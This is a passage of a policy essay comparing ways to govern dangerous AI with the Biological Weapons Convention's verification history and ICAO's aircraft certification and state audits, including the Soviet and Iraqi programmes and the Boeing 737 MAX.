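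A compute threshold would probably miss the firm. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the fine-tuning takes 3 × 10^21, the firm has added one ten-thousandth of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its developer only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. A capability rule would cover the modified model in principle, but somebody would have to know that it existed and test it. Conduct rules would be expensive for a small firm and would work better on the company that published the weights. They could require that company to test how easily outsiders can remove the safeguards. The company would have to do this before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

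None of the four rules handles all three cases, but they can be combined. The AI Act already uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and most of those duties concern conduct. A treaty could do the same, use capability tests to decide how strict the duties should be, and apply a purpose-based ban to anyone below the compute threshold.

### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that are clear, verifiable and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

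The call and the article on the OECD's site divide their examples into uses and behaviours. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons restricts a use, so it resembles a rule based on purpose. Behavioural red lines are closer to rules based on capability. The OECD article suggests that developers should build systems that refuse to help with biological weapons however a user words the request. One of the call's examples combines both approaches by banning the use of AI with superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations.

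The campaign cites precedents partly to show that agreement is possible. Its call points out that the United States and China have already accepted the principle on nuclear launches, and that all 193 UNESCO members have adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither commitment is legally binding, so they are better evidence of shared concern than of willingness to accept enforcement.

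The OECD article also uses precedents as models for the rules themselves, comparing behavioural red lines to the safeguards against reactor meltdowns and plane crashes. It proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will comply. This would combine a prohibition like the BWC's with a burden of proof like aviation's. Under the BWC itself, the accuser has to show that a laboratory's purpose is hostile. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between AI scientists, borrows another part of the aviation system. International auditors would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

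Some red lines are much easier to define than others. The OECD article describes self-replication as fairly easy to define, because a system that copies itself without permission takes identifiable actions. Power-seeking is harder. One definition in the article is an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which, read broadly, could cover an AI agent that installs a program it needs for its work.

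By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the call asked for.

### How each regime changes its rules

The call's examples include lethal autonomous weapons, and the November talks in Geneva show how much the voting rule matters. In October, 163 states backed treaty negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Geneva conference, which needed consensus, postponed the decision on whether to negotiate. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding.

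The BWC also relies on consensus. Its parties review the treaty every five years and can agree on how to interpret it. They can also amend it, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, partly by creating a body to review new science. At the time of an earlier CBW Events report (2026), the group had spent 50 working days on substantive issues and had ten left. By the end of August it had five left, and delegates had settled most of the draft text. The Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The last session was scheduled for 7–11 December (United Nations, *Session Program*, 2026).

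The BWC can function despite slow revision because its central rule rarely needs changing. An AI rule based on a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities would need revising much more often.

ICAO has a faster procedure. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, its Council, a body of 36 elected states, can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect, usually after about three months, unless a majority of all member states object, so no single state can block it. Even so, airlines may not have to comply for years. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard on tracking airliners in November 2015. The standard did not become applicable until November 2018, and several generations of frontier AI models can appear in that time.

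To make its compute threshold easier to change, the EU lets the European Commission revise it. A revision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. An international AI body could give similar powers to a technical committee.

Governments accept majority voting at ICAO partly because a state that loses a vote can still file a difference. If a state filed a difference from a limit on dangerous models, everyone else would remain exposed to whatever it built. Governments might therefore let a majority update thresholds and test methods but insist on consensus for the prohibitions.

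## Why the bioweapons convention has no inspectors

The BWC's negotiators left out inspectors because few governments in the early 1970s thought inspectors could check compliance, and the Soviet Union would not have admitted them anyway. Governments tried to add them in the 1990s and failed.

### What an inspector would have to find

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a nuclear inspector can measure the stock in a plant, compare it with the plant's books and ask about any shortfall. This method fails for germs because they multiply. If a bacterium divides every half hour, one gram becomes about a tonne in ten hours, because 20 doublings increase it roughly a millionfold. Real production takes days longer because a growing culture runs out of food and oxygen, and technicians have to move it into larger and larger tanks.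 A state could still lawfully keep a few grams in a freezer and have enough for a weapon soon after deciding to break the treaty.

The equipment is ordinary too. Vaccine makers and pesticide companies grow microbes in fermenters, which are steel tanks with controls for temperature and air. Some pesticide factories grow *Bacillus thuringiensis*, an insect-killing bacterium closely related to the one that causes anthrax, and dry it into a fine powder. A weapons plant would grow and dry anthrax bacteria in much the same way.

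Evidence also disappears quickly. Steam and bleach can sterilise a fermenter in hours. Traces of genetic material may survive, but a site that makes anthrax vaccine has a lawful reason to have traces of anthrax. Even where inspectors find a dangerous pathogen, they may not be able to tell whether the work is defensive or offensive, as the dispute over the American projects of 2001 showed. For example, someone testing a vaccine against inhaled plague has to grow plague bacteria and make an animal inhale them.

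Each of these problems is worst when inspectors are looking for a small programme. A programme large enough to supply an army needs tonnes of nutrients, specialised buildings and thousands of staff, which are harder to hide or explain away. The large Soviet and Iraqi programmes show how much inspectors can learn from such evidence.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the states that hold its official documents. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and did make some. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later put its staff at about 30,000. The armed forces also had their own laboratories. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Alibek ran a plant that shared its site with a civilian factory. He said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year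 if war came.

Western intelligence agencies suspected some of this but could not prove it. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The cause stayed in dispute for 13 years. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team of American and Russian scientists began mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

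People who had worked in the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He described a network of institutes working on weapons, including plague that resisted antibiotics. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account, since he had helped run the whole organisation. Neither satellites nor the treaty's own procedures had produced anything comparable in the 14 years between the BWC's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection.

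### What the visits to Russia settled

Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and he agreed to visits. In January 1991 a team of British and American experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. Unlike most inspectors, they knew what to look for. Alibek, who helped prepare the sites, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the hosts hid equipment and used up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, which the institute was not allowed to hold, and senior officials then denied it. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, but they had found no weapons.

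Alibek had believed the usual justification inside Biopreparat, that the United States was running a secret programme of its own. On the return visit in December 1991, he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that there was no such programme. By his account, the official report to Moscow claimed the opposite, so a visit could reassure an honest observer without making his government accept what he saw.

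By September 1992 Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed and ordered an end to it. That month Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time. Visits in 1993 and 1994 confirmed what had happened at Biopreparat, but they could not establish whether the work had stopped at sites the visitors never saw. The three governments then had to agree on rules for visiting military sites, but they never did, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

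### What inspectors found in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq, which had signed the BWC in 1972 but had not ratified it, told UNSCOM that it had no biological weapons.

Inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant for biological weapons, in 1991. Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed. The inspectors doubted this but could not disprove it by looking at tanks, so they checked the paperwork. They learned from foreign suppliers that in the late 1980s Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture that feeds bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. About 17 tonnes of it was missing. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in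 bulk.

Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

The inspectors forced Iraq to admit bulk production before Kamel left, although people often credit him with exposing the programme. The inspectors did this by accounting for supplies, much as nuclear inspectors do. This is the best evidence that intrusive inspection can work against a large biological programme.

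The conditions were unusual, though, because Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and could not lawfully refuse entry. Even so, the inspectors needed four years to establish the purpose of a plant they had already visited. They showed that Iraq had once had a programme, but could not rule out that some weapons remained. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991, without witnesses and with few records, and the inspectors could not confirm the quantities. American investigators searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no stocks.

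### VEREX and the draft protocol

Iraq's programme helped persuade BWC parties to look at verification again. At their 1991 review conference they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), two of whom had been diplomats at the negotiations, trace what followed in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*.

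VEREX evaluated 21 measures and reported in September 1993. Twelve could be carried out without access to a site, including declarations by governments, surveillance of scientific publications, data on transfers of equipment, satellite images and sampling outside the fence. The other nine required access, including interviews with staff, audits of records, medical examinations, samples from inside the plant and permanent monitoring by instruments or people. The experts found that combinations of measures would strengthen the treaty but acknowledged that some measures had technical shortcomings. The BWC Special Conference (1994), which met to consider the findings, called them a good basis for further work but noted open questions about which agents, types and quantities any future rules should cover.

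That conference created another body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group wrote the draft over 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. VEREX had only assessed measures, though some papers on AI governance describe the draft as VEREX's protocol. Besides inspections, the Ad Hoc Group had to negotiate definitions and help for developing countries.

The draft relied on three main instruments to check compliance:

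- Declarations: states would list biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites.
- Visits: a new international organisation would send small teams to declared sites, some of them chosen at random. The teams would give two weeks' notice, and the host would have a large say in what they saw.
- Investigations: a state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of a particular facility, whether or not anyone had declared it.

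Diplomats mark disputed wording with square brackets, and by 2001 the draft protocol had more than 1,200 pairs of them, according to a count by Revill and colleagues. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text. By then most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" in compliance, which suggests that they did not expect the protocol to catch a determined cheat.

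### Why the United States rejected the draft

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the compromise text or try to amend it. He gave two main reasons.

He said that the protocol would not catch cheats. Inspectors would visit declared sites, and a state with a secret weapons plant would either not declare it or clean it up during the two weeks' notice. An investigation could reach an undeclared site, but only after some other state had learned enough to request one. In the Soviet case, that knowledge came from a defector.

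He also said that the protocol "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The security concern was mainly about biodefence, because declarations and visits would have disclosed what American laboratories were preparing to defend against and where the defences were weak. The American drug and biotechnology industries also feared for their trade secrets. Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed the secret biodefence projects, some of which the United States might have had to declare under the protocol.

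Inspections could reveal too little about cheats and also too much about everyone else, though critics thought it odd to complain of both. That combination is the situation in which Coe and Vaynman's model predicts no agreement. Longer visits at shorter notice would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets. Limiting what inspectors could see would have protected those secrets but made cheating easier to hide. Mahley was in effect claiming that no level of inspection would catch enough cheating while protecting enough secrets, at least with the methods of 2001.

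It is harder to say whether he was right, because no government ever tested the protocol in operation. UNSCOM's work in Iraq suggests that auditing supplies can expose a large programme, although UNSCOM had powers that no state would grant voluntarily. Other governments criticised the American decision, but Revill and colleagues note that some major powers partly shared the concerns behind it.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop it. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that they could have done so if the rules had not required consensus. The BWC parties did not formally discuss verification again for about 20 years, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*.

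### What exists instead

Instead of inspections, the BWC has yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, that parties are supposed to file on their laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and relevant laws. Parties began filing them in 1987. The treaty does not require the reports, and no international body checks whether they are true.

Many states do not file reports. Of the 189 parties, 60 have filed every year since 2020, 76 have filed in some years and 53 have not filed at all, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). As of mid-2025, 35 had never filed. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff and continuity in government offices, not to political resistance. One overworked official may have to collect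 data from a country's health, agriculture, science and defence ministries.

So whether a state files a complete report is weak evidence of whether it is complying. The Soviet Union filed its first report in 1987, when Biopreparat was close to its peak. The reports are more useful for showing changes in an honest state's activities and giving other governments something specific to ask about.

The treaty's only permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit, which had three people in 2022. The review conference that year enlarged it "modestly", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*. The unit helps states prepare the reports and collects them, but it has no power to investigate. By contrast, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely visit commercial chemical plants.

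### The Working Group and the next review conference

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and allows it to recommend "possible legally-binding measures".

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, shows that the results are likely to be modest. For confidence-building measures, it recommends training, a better electronic system and permission for struggling states to file incomplete reports as an interim step. Parties would review the reporting forms every five years. The draft also encourages states to try voluntary transparency measures, which could include visits to one another's laboratories, but says these do not replace verification.

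The group had hoped to adopt its report in December 2025, but it ended that session with about half the text agreed and scheduled an extra session for February 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026, either formally or in informal talks. They had settled the whole section on confidence-building measures and almost all the remaining paragraphs on what future verification talks should cover. But agreement on each paragraph was provisional, so no state has to stand by the parts it accepted if the complete report fails.

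The remaining disputes were mostly about other subjects. Some countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment to them, while exporters want to keep the final decision. Delegations also disagreed over whether the bodies the report would create should make decisions by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, said that most delegations broadly supported the draft and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States objected to several passages in August and questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements in the text on verification.

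Even if states adopted the whole draft, the BWC would still have no inspectors. On verification, the draft would mainly create another open-ended working group to discuss what arrangements might be possible and whether they could be binding. The Tenth Review Conference, which would consider the recommendations, is due in 2027, and the next would be in 2032. A meeting of the parties on 14–16 December 2026 was to set the dates for the 2027 conference. The chair has urged delegations to write decisions that can take effect in 2027, so that states do not spend another five years preparing to carry them out. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might serve better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because it would cover investigations of alleged use, but moving the work there would not help anyone inspect a laboratory before an attack.

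### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it flagged a country.

Those questions still appear to be open. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues wrote that AI verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion within the BWC. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session record statements by the United States on verification, funding and scientific guidelines, but no US plan for an AI system.

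Smith and colleagues think AI could help analysts search scientific papers, satellite images, public records and states' own reports for patterns worth investigating. Nuclear safeguards analysts are exploring similar tools. AI could sooner help prepare the yearly reports. For instance, software could compare a state's new report with its previous ones and alert officials when a laboratory disappears from the list. As of March 2026, nobody had used AI even for this.

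They doubt that AI could determine whether a state is complying. The available data are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories secretly work on weapons. Suppose also that an AI system, far more accurate than anything now available, correctly flags 90% of weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so more than 95% of the accusations would be false.

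A list like that would still be valuable to inspectors, since it would narrow 10,000 sites to about 105. Without inspectors, any accused government could deny the charge and nobody could check. The BWC has no body to run such a system and no procedure for contesting its results, so Smith and colleagues warn that the system could deepen disagreements. Revill and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 about verification technology in general. They argued that even the best tools would be of little use until states agreed on how to invoke them in a particular case, and they recommended clearer procedures for consultations and complaints and a new expert study of verification methods.

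A state running a weapons programme would also know that software was scanning its publications, so it could avoid publishing incriminating work. AI may therefore make it easier to find places to inspect, but inspectors would still need to visit them.

### Whether inspectors would have made a difference

The Soviet programme is strong evidence for Wasil and colleagues' view that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. Its leaders ran it for well over a decade while the Soviet Union was a party to the treaty, with little risk that anyone could prove the violation. Alibek's experience suggests another way inspections might have helped. If Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating, regular visits to American laboratories might have weakened one of the arguments for the programme. The visits would hardly have ended the programme, since officials in Moscow were willing to ignore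 what their own delegation saw.

Guthrie sees more success in the treaty's record. He acknowledges its weak institutions but points out that biological weapons did not spread the way many people had feared, and he gives the BWC much of the credit. On this view, most governments comply because they do not want to be known for having such weapons, and the treaty's clear ban makes having them disgraceful. Inspectors might even have done harm. If a team had toured Biopreparat's institutes in 1985 without Pasechnik's information and found only vaccine research, Soviet diplomats would have cited the visit for years as proof of innocence.

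That example is a fair objection to light inspections like those in the draft protocol, but a much weaker one to inspections like UNSCOM's. Auditors with access to Soviet purchasing records might well have asked why a civilian drug company needed so much capacity, but the Soviet Union would not have let them in.

The claim that the norm has held is also hard to test, because without inspections nobody knows how many secret programmes exist. And part of the restraint has little to do with law. Many military planners regarded germs as slow and unreliable weapons that might infect their own troops, and states with nuclear weapons already had a stronger deterrent. The ban probably helped to keep most states from pursuing biological weapons, but few of them found such weapons attractive, and the ban did not stop a powerful government that did.

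### Signing an AI treaty before its verification exists

If governments become willing to agree on a treaty banning dangerous AI before anyone can verify it, they could face the same choice that the BWC's negotiators faced in 1971. Many could reasonably want to sign anyway and add verification later.

If the BWC failed because it had no inspectors, adopting AI rules without a way to check compliance would be a mistake wherever a powerful state has a strong reason to break them. The parties to an AI agreement would do better to begin with the limits they can already check, even if those are narrower than they would like. Waiting for better verification is also risky, because the BWC's parties have worked on it, with long interruptions, since 1991 and still have none, and AI developers will not pause for negotiations that long.

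If the norm has been the main restraint on biological weapons, an early ban makes more sense. It would give officials and engineers a rule to cite when they refuse to join a prohibited project, and it would make secret violations embarrassing to admit. But a norm on its own would probably restrain frontier AI developers less than it has restrained weapons biologists, because armies and companies want the most capable models they can get, and there is no equivalent of the old revulsion against spreading disease.

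False reassurance that a rival is complying would also be more dangerous under an AI agreement than under the BWC. States that complied with the BWC while the Soviet Union broke it gave up a weapon they mostly did not want. But if a misleading inspection led a state to slow its AI work, it could fall behind a rival in technology that matters to its whole economy and its armed forces. If both sides expected this, each would have a reason to cheat first.

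Governments that decide to sign early could still avoid some of the BWC's difficulties. They could extend majority voting from thresholds and test methods to inspection methods, so that no single party could block them as the United States blocked the protocol. This rule would have to be in the original text, because a state that benefits from weak verification has no reason to give up its veto later. They could also make the main limits expire unless the parties had agreed on working verification by a fixed date. That would put pressure on states that want the treaty to continue, but give states that dislike the limits a reason to stall.

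Pasechnik and Alibek had to leave their country to report what they knew. An AI treaty could also require its parties to let employees of companies and state laboratories report violations to an international body without punishment. A government determined to cheat would ignore this requirement, so the other parties would need to offer asylum to those who report.

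## How civil aviation certifies aircraft and audits states

Unlike the BWC, civil aviation has inspectors at almost every level. Most of them work for national regulators, airlines or manufacturers, not for ICAO.

### The chain of certificates

A new airliner needs several approvals before it carries passengers. The regulator in the manufacturer's country issues a type certificate, certifying that the design meets the safety rules, and approves the factory that will build it. The country that registers each finished aircraft then issues it a certificate of airworthiness. The airline needs an operator's certificate, which shows that it can train crews, maintain its fleet and run flights safely.

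Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, Kenya accepts a Brazilian airliner's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. The article does not cover type certificates, which regulators accept under separate agreements, usually after a shorter review of their own. Either way, a passenger on a foreign aircraft depends on the competence of a regulator in another country.

### The one-in-a-billion target

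To certify an aircraft's systems, engineers start by listing what could go wrong. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors would have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all steering. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to meet the rules, ranks these conditions by severity and sets stricter limits for the worse ones:

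| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

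The manufacturer must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophic condition. A part that almost never breaks still needs a backup if its loss would bring the aircraft down. The FAA allows rare exceptions, such as for a failure that is extremely implausible on physical grounds.

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic condition separately. British regulators worked it out in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with Concorde. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That made one accident in 10 million hours the most they would accept from all of Concorde's systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and shared the total equally among them:

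10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The 100 was a convenient assumption. The FAA warns that the figures are not targets for the accident rate, but it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. With 100 such conditions, there would be about nine catastrophes on average, so in a safe design most conditions must be much rarer than the limit allows.

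### How engineers support a figure they cannot test

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a given number of hours, a tester needs about three times that many hours without one. Directly demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours. A test programme that flew 5,000 hours without a failure would support a limit of only about one failure in 1,700 hours, which is about 600,000 times too high.

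Rather than test a whole system for a billion hours, engineers measure how often its parts fail and calculate how those failures combine. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of two control computers, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can check that figure by running 35 computers for a year. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same one-hour flight is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in ten billion, which is well within the limit.

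The calculation depends heavily on the two computers failing independently. If just one in every 1,000 computer failures comes from something that disables both, such as an overheated equipment bay, the probability of losing both rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. In 1989 debris from a failed engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10, and the crash killed more than 100 people. Engineers therefore study where parts sit in the aircraft and what could damage several at once.

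Hidden failures cause a similar problem, because a backup that has already failed gives no protection. One method the FAA accepts is to keep the probability that a backup has already failed below one in 1,000. If a backup fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average, mechanics or an automatic test must check it every 100 hours to meet that limit.

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot measure its failure rate the way they measure a pump's. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it could be in. It instead accepts a disciplined development process, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the finished system meets it. The process is stricter when a failure could have worse consequences.

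The FAA does not estimate the probability of pilots' mistakes. A safety analysis may assume that pilots will correct a fault if they would recognise it and could correct it without too much work.

### How ICAO audits a regulator

ICAO began its audits in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors ask whether a state has eight things, including an aviation law, enough qualified staff, a process for licensing airlines and a way to make sure that known problems get fixed. They work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how it turns the answers into an "effective implementation" score:

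score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and the auditors find 210 of its answers unsatisfactory, the state scores 70%. A state that builds no aircraft can skip the questions on design and manufacture.

The world average audit score reached 69% in 2025, according to figures ICAO published in July 2026. Ten years of audits had raised it by only about six points by the end of 2024. Singapore scored 99.7% in a 2022 audit, the highest result any state had achieved, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *Singapore's Aviation Safety Regime Robust and Effective* (2022). Some states have scored below 40%, and ICAO had not yet audited six of its members by the end of 2024.

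States are better at writing laws than at acting on them. At the end of 2024, they satisfied an average of 78% of ICAO's audit questions about aviation law but only 57% of those about resolving safety problems. In ICAO's region for western and central Africa, the average for resolving safety problems was 36%. A third of member states struggled to update their rules promptly when ICAO changed a standard. This weakness would matter more for AI rules, which would change faster.

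The score measures a regulator's abilities, so it can be a poor guide to the danger of flying. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported a score of 70.05%, lower than in its previous audit, although ICAO had found no significant safety issues there. Each question also counts equally in the overall score, but ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

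ICAO issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state lets an airline or another licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that the warning is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

The audits are slow and small in scale. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and postponed seven, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). It identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. Some states' results are now so old that ICAO is considering a time limit on them.

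It is hard to establish whether the audits have prevented crashes. Airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, and ICAO partly credits its audits for the long decline in crashes. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same period. Repeat audits are better evidence that the programme strengthens regulators. ICAO found that states' scores rose between audits in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.

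### Thailand's repairs to its regulator

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its Department of Civil Aviation had too few qualified inspectors and had certified airlines without checking them properly. Thailand scored 33.53%, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*. That June, after Thailand missed the deadline for correcting the problem, ICAO put a red flag beside its name on a public website.

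The department had also been running airports, so it was regulating some of its own operations. In October 2015 the government replaced it with a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, and moved the airports to another department. The new authority brought in British experts, trained more inspectors and began recertifying the country's international airlines from scratch. On 1 September 2017 it barred airlines that had not finished recertification from flying abroad. Other countries had placed restrictions on Thai airlines, which gave the government a strong reason to persist.

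ICAO removed the flag that autumn, when Thailand's score was still only 41.11%. Thailand had dealt with the immediate danger but still had hundreds of smaller deficiencies. Its score reached 65.83% in May 2019, then dropped to 61.60% in January 2022 because ICAO had changed the questions and recalculated every state's result. Asian Aviation reports that Thailand has scored highly since then.

Thailand's example shows that outside auditors can get a sovereign state to rebuild a weak regulator. But Thailand needed more than two years to get the red flag removed, even though other countries already knew how to regulate aviation and could lend experts. An AI regulator that failed an audit would find few experienced people to help it.

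### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, is one of the most experienced in the world, but it approved an airliner with a fatal flaw. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 to compete with a new Airbus. The engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose easier to pull up too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

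MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, then push it down again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during development extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

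Boeing's safety analysis classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

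In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. By then the worldwide fleet had been in service for less than two years and had probably flown one or two million hours, so the failure had occurred at roughly 1,000 times the permitted rate.

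Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and activate only once per event. European regulators did their own review and approved its return in January 2021. ICAO's audits could not have caught the fault, because its auditors do not examine aircraft designs.

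### Leaving tests to the developer

Many of the people who checked the MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, and by the end of the process the agency had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans. It has relied on delegation for decades because manufacturers employ far more specialists than it does. But in a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised staff, 39% reported undue pressure from the company.

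The accident rate had fallen for a long time under delegation, so the MAX is weak evidence against developer testing in general. The greater failure was that Boeing controlled what the FAA understood about the risk. Boeing chose the classification that determined how much protection MCAS needed, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful the software had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

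An AI company could make the same mistake without faking a test. It might decide that a model fell below the threshold for strict biological-weapons safeguards, then give the model new tools without repeating the assessment. If a regulator delegated the tests, it would still need to decide for itself how dangerous a failure could be and which changes require a new review.

Congress changed the American system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act gave the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees could act on the agency's behalf, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions on new critical features before the agency had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would respond. In its 2024 guidance, the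 FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act.

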